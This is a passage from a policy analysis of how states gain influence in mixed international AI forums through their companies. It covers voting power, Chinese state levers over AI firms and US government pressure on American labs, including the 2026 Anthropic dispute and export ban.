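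Power indices give the same result. If the nine states in the example had to be unanimous, A's Banzhaf measure would be 1/256 and its Shapley–Shubik index 1/9. The Banzhaf measure is so small because it assumes that the other eight states vote at random and so almost never all say yes, whereas real delegations negotiate until they can. Adding two companies that obey A would leave both figures unchanged, while adding two independent companies with vetoes would lower them to 1/1,024 and 1/11, since A would then need their consent too. *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* (2009) finds that taking over another seat always helps under unanimity. It helps by removing a possible objector, which makes it easier to get a decision through but no easier to stop one.

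Woodrow Wilson used the argument about vetoes in 1919, when he toured the United States to win support for the League of Nations. His opponents complained that the British Empire would have six votes in the League's Assembly, one each for Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Africa and India, while the United States would have one. Wilson (1919), in his *Address at the Stadium in Balboa Park in San Diego, California*, replied that the League could take no active step without a unanimous Council, on which the United States would sit. He was "more satisfied to be one and count six" than to have six votes that counted only as six. He made exceptions for admitting new members and advising a country to reconsider a treaty, which a majority of the Assembly could do. The six votes would count as six in those cases, though nobody had to follow the advice.

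The Senate was not persuaded. One text of a proposed reservation to the treaty, printed in *The Senate and the League of Nations* by Teaching American History, would have freed the United States from any League decision in which a member and its dominions had together cast more than one vote. On 9 March 1920 senators adopted an amended version by 57 votes to 20, according to Voteview's *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 226*. Until the United States had as many votes as any member and its self-governing dominions combined, it would not be bound by such a decision unless Congress had already consented. The United States never joined the League. Wilson had the stronger argument about vetoes, but many senators evidently objected to the unequal count itself. A mixed forum that relies on consensus to answer the charge of double representation may meet the same reaction.

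A second seat can still matter in a consensus body when the rules exclude the state itself. The OSCE may act without a member's consent if that member has committed "clear, gross and uncorrected" violations of its commitments. It used this "consensus minus one" rule to suspend Yugoslavia in July 1992. The rule was of little use against Russia after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The OSCE's chairman at the time, quoted in Interfax-Ukraine's *OSCE countries don't have common opinion on issue of further participation*, explained that at least 56 of the 57 members would have to agree. PISM, a Polish institute for international affairs, observed that Belarus could therefore block the decision on Russia's behalf. The two countries had said that they coordinated their positions in the organisation. *When Authoritarians Undermine Multilateral Institutions*, an article in Just Security,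 makes the general point that the OSCE cannot expel a member that can count on one other vote. If the rules also required a company's consent, an obedient company could restore its home state's veto in the same way.

Russia and Belarus also jointly vetoed Estonia as the OSCE's next chair. Russia could have blocked Estonia alone, so Belarus's veto did not change the formal result, though a second objector presumably made Russia look less isolated.

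The Paris Call works differently because governments and companies choose whether to sign it, and one that refuses can't block the text. The bargaining takes place before the signing, when a host who wants a particular company's name on the declaration may soften the wording to get it. A government could gain from such concessions without signing, provided that its company insisted on what the government wanted.

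### Influence without votes

The UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva shows how little the voting indices cover. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) describes representatives of governments, businesses and academia speaking in favour of adaptable rules, technical cooperation and human rights, but mentions no vote. It attributes some proposals only to "participants", without distinguishing states from companies. Such an account can make a proposal put forward by a government and three of its companies look like the general view of the meeting.

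Speaking time is the easiest part of this influence to calculate. If nine states share the floor equally, each has 11 per cent of it. If A's two companies also get equal time, A's own share falls to 9 per cent, but A and its companies together have 27 per cent. Wilson thought such an advantage harmless. In *The Pueblo Speech* (1919), he called the Dominions' seats "speaking parts" and said they could not turn into five votes against the United States. He added that people weigh opinions rather than count them.

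His point about weighing implies that an obedient company's argument loses its value once listeners know the company is obedient, although its vote still counts the same. Suppose a delegate from a small country thinks a technical claim is as likely to be true as false, and believes that state A is right about such claims 70 per cent of the time. When A supports the claim, the delegate should put its probability at 70 per cent. If an equally reliable and independent company then agrees, the probability rises to 84 per cent. If the delegate knows that the company merely repeats A's view, it should stay at 70 per cent. If the delegate thinks the company copies A half the time, it should be about 75 per cent. A state therefore gains most from a company that does what the state wants but that others believe to be independent. A company that sometimes visibly disagrees with its government will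 be more persuasive when it agrees.

Drafting gives a company influence that depends less on such trust, because wording has the same effect whoever proposed it. Under the Élysée version of the Paris Call, policy makers, researchers and developers are to build the common evaluation framework together, supported by shared technical standards, tools and methods. The American signers can therefore claim a part in this work even without their government. Whoever chooses the tests will decide much of what counts as a safe model. The declaration also has some diplomatic standing, since the Dutch government published it as a "diplomatic statement" under the title *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

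Chairing a body can matter even where every member has a veto. The Helsinki Commission (2017), a US government agency that follows the OSCE, says the chair has some executive authority and appoints the heads of the OSCE's field missions. Just Security's article gives examples. In 2022 Poland, then the chair, kept Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, from attending the ministers' meeting in Łódź because of the European Union's ban on Russian flights. A year later North Macedonia, then the chair, opened its airspace so that he could attend. When Russia blocked the OSCE's human rights conference, Poland set up another outside the regular budget and paid for it with voluntary contributions. Neither country needed extra votes to do these things. A company executive chairing a mixed forum would not control airspace, but could influence the agenda, the list of speakers and the first draft of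 the conclusions.

A company can also help its home government by supplying expertise and information, which requires even less obedience. A government that wants to know whether a proposed test is practical can ask one of its companies, while officials from a country without such companies may have to ask the same company or do without. Executives also hear what other delegations want, where they disagree and what they might concede. If they pass this on, their home state enters the next negotiation better prepared, even if the companies argue against its policy in public. The copying-rate formula would assign such a company a *q* of zero and leave out this contribution. An executive who talks freely may also reveal the limits of the home government's position to other delegations.

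### Companies in place of an absent state

In the 11-seat example, a company adds 0.246 × (*q* − *r*) to its home state's influence whether or not the state has its own seat. A state without a seat lacks the 0.246 that its own vote would have given it. A perfectly obedient company would replace that vote in full, while one that copied the state half the time and never opposed it would replace half. Whether the state has its own seat matters more under consensus, because a state without one has no veto, and an obedient company with the right to object would give it a veto.

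In a forum without votes, an absent state can influence the text through its companies without being bound by it. The state may also test an idea through a company and disown the idea if others react badly. Others will believe the denial only if the company has some record of acting for itself, which requires the government to give up some control over it.

The US government's recent conduct nearly matches this case. In June 2026 it rejected attempts to build a global framework for governing AI (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). At a summit in Washington, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg instead presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity and urged governments not to approach AI mainly through restriction. The US government did not sign the Paris Call in November, but *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took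 part in the meeting, along with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and the president of Microsoft.

The United States thus took part in the discussion without making any commitments. That is convenient for a government, but it is weak evidence that the government planned it. The American companies signed less than five months after their government had rejected a global framework, which is hard to reconcile with a high copying rate. Their decision is easier to explain if they wanted predictable rules for their own business, or hoped to influence rules that other countries would write anyway.

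Relying on companies in this way also has drawbacks for a government. A company cannot ratify a treaty, offer a trade concession or promise that its rivals will comply. Other countries may treat the companies' consent as a sign of official approval and hold Washington to positions it never took.

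## How the Chinese state can steer its AI companies

How often a company copies its home state depends partly on what the state can do to it. A *lever* is anything a state can use to reward, punish or command a company, such as a contract, a licence or an export ban. The Chinese government has many levers and added several in 2026. It has used them to undo a sale, keep executives in the country and decide which technology may leave. There is no public record of Beijing telling an AI company how to speak or vote in a mixed forum, so any claim that Beijing controls a company's seat is an inference.

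### Levers inside the company

China's Company Law requires companies to let the Communist Party set up an organisation inside them and to support its activities. The Party's charter calls for one wherever three or more Party members work. In state-owned companies, this organisation discusses major decisions before the managers take them. In private companies, which include most of the leading AI developers, it promotes Party policy, checks that the company obeys the law and looks after staff, but the law gives it no vote on strategy.

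ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, offered to give the Party a larger role when it came under pressure from regulators. In April 2018 regulators ordered it to close an app for sharing jokes. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, published an apology in which he promised to strengthen Party work in the company and to raise the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. A Party secretary who is also a senior manager could easily pass on what officials want said abroad, but this is a guess.

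A *golden share* is a small state holding, usually about 1 per cent, that carries special rights. In April 2021 state investors, including a fund linked to China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary. They gained the right to appoint one of its three directors and chose an official from the regulator. A similar holding in one of Alibaba's media subsidiaries became public in January 2023. Both stakes are in Chinese subsidiaries that handle online content, and TikTok has said that the ByteDance stake gives the state no say over business outside China. That is probably right about the state's legal rights, but a director from the regulator might still influence that business through informal requests.

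Foreign governments worry most about Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017. It obliges all organisations and citizens to support and assist state intelligence work "in accordance with law" and to keep secret what they learn of it. The article makes no exception for activity abroad. In 2018 Huawei gave American regulators a Chinese law firm's opinion that the law did not let the government order back doors in telecoms equipment. Jerome Cohen, an American scholar of Chinese law, thought the wording hardly mattered, because Huawei could not refuse an order from the government or the Party.

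Because of the secrecy clause, the absence of public cases proves little. But the duty covers intelligence work, which doesn't clearly include telling a company which safety standard to support. It applies much more clearly to passing on information, so an executive who hears in private what foreign delegates would concede could have to report it. The law also reduces Beijing's influence to some extent, since delegates who know about it will trust Chinese companies less.

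### Permission to release and export

A developer must satisfy the regulator before offering a generative model to the Chinese public. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes rules from 2023 under which a model must reflect "core socialist values" and appear in a public registry before launch. Under the technical standard TC260-003, developers must sample 4,000 items from each source of training data and drop the source if more than 5 per cent of the items contain "illegal and negative" information.

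The rules apply to services in China, but they also affect how Chinese models behave abroad. DeepSeek's models refuse to discuss the events of 4 June 1989 and repeat the official position on Taiwan. According to Wong and Fedasiuk, this bias remains when researchers download a model, remove its basic filters and run it on their own machines. Beijing has therefore shaped what a Chinese product tells foreign users, regardless of what the company's staff might say at a conference.

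Registration also gives Chinese companies a commercial reason to agree with Beijing. If other countries adopt similar rules, Chinese models will already comply, while American developers will have to build a separate version or leave the market. Wong and Fedasiuk present this as a danger to American business and want Washington to compete in standards bodies. It also matters for double representation, because a Chinese company may support Beijing's proposals to save money. The company would then agree with Beijing more often without being more likely to copy its position.

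The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are countries, so Chinese companies have no seats of their own, and the Standardization Administration of China represents China. Wong and Fedasiuk cite a Chinese government count of 505 proposals to ISO and its electrical counterpart in 2025. A Chinese company needs official support to get its method into either body's standards, so officials can choose which companies' ideas go forward.

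Export controls gave the state a more direct way to steer AI companies in October 2026, when the commerce and science ministries published a draft list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The draft adds 14 bans and 26 restrictions, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), and 23 of the 40 technologies concern AI. Public consultation closed on 15 November, but exporters had to register some transfers from the day the draft appeared, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

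Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, summarises an explanation of China's draft export rules from a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. The draft would ban exports of large models trained on what China classes as "core data", and of agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. It also sets thresholds for large models: more than 10²⁶ operations of training computation, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a world top-ten ranking for capability. DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and received permission to release models openly and license them abroad.

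Joint research and work on international standards would automatically receive a licence. Exports connected with cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, the Shanghai body that gives companies no seats, would get extra support. Beijing could therefore make one forum's projects easier for its companies than another's without telling them what to say in either forum.

The draft also suggests that the companies can influence the state. According to AsiaOne, Reuters reported in July that officials were discussing limits on overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, which signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu. The October draft does not restrict access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told the CCTV-linked account that officials had changed some AI controls after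 the first draft, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns. The account had an interest in presenting the rules as reasonable, but the exemptions do protect the companies' main ways of selling abroad.

### Permission to travel

The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visits to the United States. It said one start-up founder had cancelled an American trip in 2024 on Beijing's instructions. It also reported that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had declined an invitation to the Paris summit in February 2025, but did not say that officials were responsible. In March 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that some DeepSeek staff had been required to hand in their passports. Both outlets relied on unnamed sources.

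The reported travel limits have since grown. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？* on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, summarises a September 2026 Bloomberg report, again based on unnamed sources. According to the report, some of the top AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek had needed approval to go abroad since earlier in the year. Officials had now told some executives in AI and chipmaking that their spouses and children needed approval too, even for short trips. Bloomberg added that this was not a blanket ban and that it was unclear whether it covered the families of all restricted staff.

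Since 15 September 2026, a published State Council regulation has allowed exit bans on citizens who break the rules on technology exports in ways that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. CISTEC, a Japanese centre for export-control research, argues in *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026) that Article 4 gives a clear basis for exit bans even when no particular export rule has been broken, if officials see a possible threat to national security. In *841 号令深度解读*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, 宋 and 管 (2026) stress that the regulation does not create a general requirement to get permission to leave. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told the news agency AFP that the terms were vague and easy to adjust, and that outsiders would learn their scope only from actual cases (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*,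 2026).

Of all these levers, control over travel affects corporate seats most directly, because the state can use it to decide who fills them. An executive who needs approval for future trips also has a reason to be careful on the current one. But if the government keeps its best engineers at home, it gives up the voice they would have had. DeepSeek was missing from every forum counted above. Travel limits may be part of the reason, although the company may also have received few invitations or had little interest in them.

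### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus is an AI agent that can browse the internet and write reports on its own. The start-up behind it, Butterfly Effect, began in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it turned Manus into a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta then bought Manus for about 2 billion dollars. Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) reports that the sale was complete by late December 2025.

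China's commerce ministry announced on 8 January 2026 that it would look into Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus. In March the authorities barred two Manus co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China (The Next Web, *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*, 2026). On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, blocked the purchase and told the parties in a brief notice to "unwind the deal" (Gordon, *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, 2026).

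By June, Manus's original investors, including Tencent and the venture firms HSG and ZhenFund, were planning to buy the company back from Meta for 2 billion dollars, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). Manus was also considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. In August it told some users that it would delete data they had created since the sale. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reports that by early September the company was operating independently again under its founders.

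Classifying companies by headquarters would have made Manus Singaporean and, after the sale, American. The Chinese government still had enough power over the company, through its founders and its origins, to reverse a completed purchase by one of the largest American companies. New rules on outbound investment, in force since 1 July 2026, should make it harder for other companies to move abroad as Manus did. Reed Smith's *China strengthens oversight of overseas investment with new regulations on outbound investment* (2026) describes supervision at every stage of an investment and a broader definition of investment.

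Beijing used its power here to keep technology and people, and the reports do not mention Manus's public statements. Other founders will have noticed how much the state could take from them. Some will probably be more careful about contradicting officials abroad, but this case cannot confirm that.

### Money, computing and the "national team"

State money reaches AI companies through national and local funds. A national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan (roughly 8 billion dollars) began in January 2025. That March, Zhipu raised at least a billion yuan from investors that included state funds in Hangzhou, then 500 million from a state company in Zhuhai and 300 million from one in Chengdu. City governments also give start-ups vouchers that cover part of their computing bills. None of this money is known to come with conditions about international meetings, but a company that hopes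 to raise more has a reason to avoid embarrassing its backers.

The Chinese state can encourage AI companies to use domestic chips, but its encouragement has limits. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had urged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. After persistent technical problems, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and tried to use Huawei's to run the model. DeepSeek also has other sources of money. Stan mentions a reported 15 billion dollars from Tencent and the battery maker CATL in October 2026.

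The "national AI team" is China's closest equivalent to a list of national champions in AI. In 2017 the science ministry asked Baidu to lead an open platform for self-driving cars, Alibaba one for city management, Tencent one for medical imaging and iFlytek one for speech. SenseTime joined for computer vision in 2018, and by 2019 the team had 15 companies. Membership brought prestige and a role in domestic standards. In 2019 SenseTime led a group of 27 companies and institutes that was to write a national standard for facial recognition. The list is now a poor guide to which companies matter, since neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, existed when the ministry drew it up.

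### Industry bodies

Some Chinese organisations that appear to speak for industry have close ties to a ministry. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance started in 2017 under the guidance of four government bodies, including the planning commission and the industry ministry. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under that ministry, runs the alliance's secretariat. CAICT also writes tests for AI models. Wong and Fedasiuk note that one of these tests covers "sensitive politics" such as territorial sovereignty.

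In December 2024 the Alliance published safety commitments that 17 companies signed, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent. They resemble the Seoul commitments, which Zhipu was the only Chinese company to have signed by then. Most of these companies therefore made their public promise on AI safety through a body that a ministry's think tank administers. It is not documented whether the ministry dictated the wording or the companies wanted something they could show to foreign customers.

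The China AI Safety and Development Association appeared in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, as a counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes. It is a network of research institutions, including Tsinghua University and CAICT. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* treats it as a technical network alongside the ministries, and finds that Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator". The association's experts can explain Chinese views to foreigners with some official approval, but they cannot commit the government.

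Neither the Alliance nor the Association is a company, so a count of corporate seats, or a limit on them, would leave both out. If a forum gave the Alliance an industry seat and the Association a research seat, CAICT would have a connection to both, and the industry ministry would have a connection to CAICT.

### The meetings that did not happen

In July 2026 members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, visited Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai. They had asked to meet leaders in AI, robotics and biotechnology, according to USCC's *U.S.-China Commission Departs for Fact-Finding Trip to China* (2026). Afterwards the vice-chair, Mike Kuiken, said they had not got many of the meetings they sought, including some with leading technology companies, "and that is itself a data point". The delegation did meet Chinese officials, think tanks and industry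 representatives, according to USCC's *U.S.-China Commission Returns from Fact-Finding Trip to China* (2026).

The commission named no company and gave no reason. Its statement leaves open whether the companies themselves refused or somebody else held up the requests. *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) describes what happened as a decision by China's biggest technology companies and reports analysts' view that it reflected Beijing's increasingly selective approach to AI diplomacy. The analysts may be right, but they inferred an official policy from the companies' behaviour.

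A cautious lawyer would have advised the companies against the meeting even without a call from Beijing. Congress created the commission to examine the national security risks of trade with China, and anything an executive said could have ended up in its annual report. The visitors also arrived while the United States was accusing Moonshot AI of improperly using Anthropic's models.

About a month later, Senator Steve Daines visited technology companies in Hangzhou and Guangzhou, as CSIS's *The Decline of China and Taiwan Codels* notes, so Chinese companies were evidently not under a general ban on receiving American politicians. The state may have allowed some guests and refused others, or the companies themselves may have preferred a friendlier guest. The visit fits both explanations equally well, and only an account from inside a company or a written instruction could show which is correct.

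### Why control is incomplete

Milhaupt and Zheng (2015) argue in *Beyond Ownership* that the Chinese state has less control over state-owned firms, and more over private ones, than its shares suggest. Critics often judge a Chinese company's loyalty by who owns it, which on this account misleads them about both kinds of firm. Large, successful companies, whether state-owned or private, dominate their markets, receive subsidies, stay close to officials and carry out state policy.

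In a talk that Borkson summarised, Milhaupt said that state-owned firms pay the government low dividends and sometimes refuse to carry out its policies, notably on real estate. He gave ZTE as an example of mixed ownership, saying its ultimate shareholders were 51 per cent state and 49 per cent private. ZTE now has the only Chinese seat on the AI for Good Global Commission. Milhaupt and Zheng's argument implies that the other members can predict little about ZTE's behaviour from the state's 51 per cent share, and that replacing it with a fully private Chinese company shouldn't reassure them much.

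Milhaupt and Zheng attribute the pattern to capture, in which successful companies gain influence over the officials who are supposed to direct them. If so, a position shared by a company and Beijing may have started with the company. They wrote before the National Intelligence Law, the ByteDance golden share and the crackdown on technology companies that began in late 2020. Their point about control over private companies has held up well. Capture now seems a less convincing description of the technology industry, though the October export rules suggest that officials still listen to companies.

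Chinese companies sometimes defy a regulator. Didi, a ride-hailing company, listed its shares in New York in June 2021 although the Cyberspace Administration had suggested that it wait. Within days the regulator had its app removed from Chinese app stores. Didi later left the New York exchange, and in 2022 it was fined about 8 billion yuan. In September 2026 the same regulator was checking DeepSeek and Moonshot, both invited to speak to the UN Security Council, on suspicion of passing users' queries to Anthropic's Claude. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) attributes this report to the technology site Gizmodo. If the suspicion was correct, the companies had put a better product ahead of the state's concern for data. Such cases show that Chinese companies have aims of their own, and Didi's shows that pursuing them against official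 advice can bring heavy penalties.

The state also doesn't always have one position for a company to copy. Asia Society lists the internet regulator, the planning commission, the army and the ministries for industry, science, foreign affairs, state security and public security among the bodies with a stake in AI policy. Cities also compete with each other. Zhipu is based in Beijing, but Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu all invested in it within a month, each presumably hoping for jobs and offices in return. A mayor who wants a company to grow abroad will give it different advice from a security official who wants its engineers to stay in China.

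How often a Chinese company copies the state's position probably varies a great deal with the subject. Its engineers may have no official line on how to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge, and may say what they think. But the leadership has made its position plain on Taiwan and on whether the UN should lead AI governance, so an executive would know what to say without being instructed.

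## How the US government can steer American AI labs

The US government influences AI companies mainly by buying from them and by licensing what they sell abroad. It has no equivalent of a Party organisation inside them, and it doesn't decide which of their executives may travel. Outsiders know more about its methods than about Beijing's, partly because Anthropic sued in March 2026 and the two sides had to file emails, memos and sworn statements in court. A longer list of documented cases of American pressure therefore doesn't mean American pressure is heavier.

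### The government as a customer

By mid-July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The companies wanted more than money from government work. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for a nominal $1.

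Government work brings approvals that rivals cannot get quickly. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret projects. Private customers probably see such a clearance as a sign of reliability, so a company that loses the government's trust can lose private customers too.

A large buyer can also change the terms for every seller at once. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI service contracts permit "any lawful use". The order forced each supplier to choose between its own rules and the government's, but the clause covers military work and does not affect what a company says at an international meeting.

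### Testing and early access

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests new models for dangerous abilities such as helping with cyberattacks. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In August 2024, the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave government scientists access to new models before release.

Executive Order 14409, which Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to give the government early access. Kerry (2026) reports in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* that negotiations cut the review period from 90 days to 30. Axios' *Scoop* credits the order's ban on mandatory licensing to White House adviser David Sacks, who thought licensing would let the biggest labs capture their regulator.

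Through these arrangements, officials learn early what a model can do, and the company learns early what worries officials. People who have spent weeks on the same test results will tend to describe the risks in the same terms when they meet foreigners, even if neither side copies the other.

### Help and hindrance with exports

Under a presidential order of July 2025, the Commerce Department invites groups of companies to propose "full-stack" export packages, which bundle chips, data centres, models and applications for foreign buyers. Selected packages can receive federal loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. The programme supports a wider plan, quoted by Kerry, to "drive adoption of American AI systems, computing hardware, and standards throughout the world". Of the US government's levers, this one comes closest to paying for a company's voice, because a company that wants its package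 chosen has a reason to defend American standards wherever other countries discuss theirs.

The department can also stop a single company's exports by sending it a letter. In 2022 it wrote to Nvidia that the company needed a licence to sell its best AI chips to China. In August 2025 Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences.

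That same month the government agreed to take nearly 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, about two weeks after Trump had called on Intel's chief executive to resign. The stake is about ten times the size of the Chinese state's golden share in ByteDance's subsidiary, but it carries fewer rights, because the US government gets no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

### Executives in uniform

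In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve. They joined Detachment 201, a new unit that advises on technology. The four were Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, Shyam Sankar of the defence software company Palantir, and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI who was advising the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Reserve officers must follow lawful orders while on duty, but the Army has no authority over their civilian jobs.

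A year later, Trump asked officials to start building an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of experts from outside government. He made the request in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy for military and intelligence use of AI.

Like a Party secretary who is also a senior manager in a Chinese company, each of the four executives has a duty to the state as well as to an employer. The Army announced their names and ranks, however, so other delegations can take the connection into account. If a forum seated one of them as a company representative, it would also be seating an American officer, and foreign delegates could reasonably ask which role came first.

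### Anthropic's refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms always barred them from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision. Anthropic relied on the agencies to follow these terms. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the company could not see what the defence department asked Claude to do, and could not alter or switch off a model after delivering it.

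In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. The company dropped most but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing law. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

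Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until five o'clock on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The judge later pointed out that a company can hardly be both a danger to national security and essential to it.

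Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the firm a "radical left, woke company". Hegseth then announced that no company working with the military could do any business with Anthropic. That evening OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. A formal designation of Anthropic followed on 3 March.

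Hegseth's ban on contractors threatened far more revenue than the $200 million agreement was worth. Anthropic estimated that it could lose between half and all of its revenue from clients linked to the department, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm. The government's strongest means of pressure was therefore its influence over Anthropic's other customers.

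Officials did not act as if they feared sabotage. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the case for the designation, emailed Amodei on 4 March that they were "very close" to a new agreement. In April Anthropic announced its Mythos model and briefed several agencies on it. According to news reports cited by the court, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA began using it around the same time.

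### The export ban

Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June. The memorandum requires agencies to make sure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces rely on, disable it, or change it without the government's approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" against these policies. The rule extends to subcontracts. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

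The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets this as an order to drop companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. The wording is less clear, because it refers to a company's "capability" to prevent use, and Anthropic had only a contractual term that it could not enforce technically. Officials could probably apply the rule to such terms if they wanted to. Breaking Defense likewise describes the memorandum as aimed at Anthropic, and notes that the exceptions could allow the use of Mythos, which the NSA was using.

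The memorandum came three days after the executive order on testing. Ward & Berry, a law firm for government contractors, argues in *Harden It or Ship It?* that the two documents together give companies competing instructions, because the White House wanted both protection from AI-related cyber risks and faster adoption of advanced AI. Anthropic soon faced an extreme form of this conflict.

On Friday 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, would need an export licence for every location outside the United States and every foreign person inside it. An administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards. The administration had asked Anthropic to pause the models' release, without success. The official added that the models had to stay locked down until the government's own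 systems were better protected, perhaps within weeks.

Anthropic called the licensing order a misunderstanding, but within hours it cut off all customers, including Americans, to be sure it complied. By contrast, it had resisted the Pentagon for months over a contract term and had declined a request to wait. Anthropic's testing agreement with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did not prevent the ban. Cooperation may be voluntary under the executive order, but companies now know that the Commerce Department can respond to a refusal with a licensing order.

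Five days after the letter, Amodei sat with Trump and the other G7 leaders at Évian, where he joined a call for a coalition under American leadership. Only the Commerce Department could let his best models back on the market, which would have given any executive reason to be careful. But Amodei had argued for a coalition of democracies as early as 2024, so the ban cannot be the source of his view.

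The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that access began to return on 1 July. The ban had lasted 18 days. Miller adds that Anthropic worked with the government before the decision. This could mean anything from explaining the safeguards to accepting conditions in private. Private conditions would matter more for the company's independence than the ban itself.

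The ban also damaged the government's own export plans. Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary in 2013, compares the ban to Edward Snowden's leaks that year, which included an NSA slide with the logos of American internet companies. After the leaks, foreign customers began looking for alternatives, and their distrust lasted even after the companies began publishing how few intelligence requests they received. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called the Anthropic ban "another wake-up call" for Europe. Kerry counts 46 countries putting public money into about 135 AI projects of their own.

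Foreign delegates may be wary of Anthropic's promises even if they don't think it obeys the US government. If an American company tells a forum that it will give all countries access to a safety tool or a model, Washington can cancel the offer overnight. This power weakens the company's position in the forum.

### The lawsuits

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. The laws were a 2010 provision, Section 3252 of the US Code's title on the armed forces, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

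| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| Emergency ruling | Blocked the designation, 26 March | Left the designation in force, 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 25 September |
| Position in late November 2026 | Struck down | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

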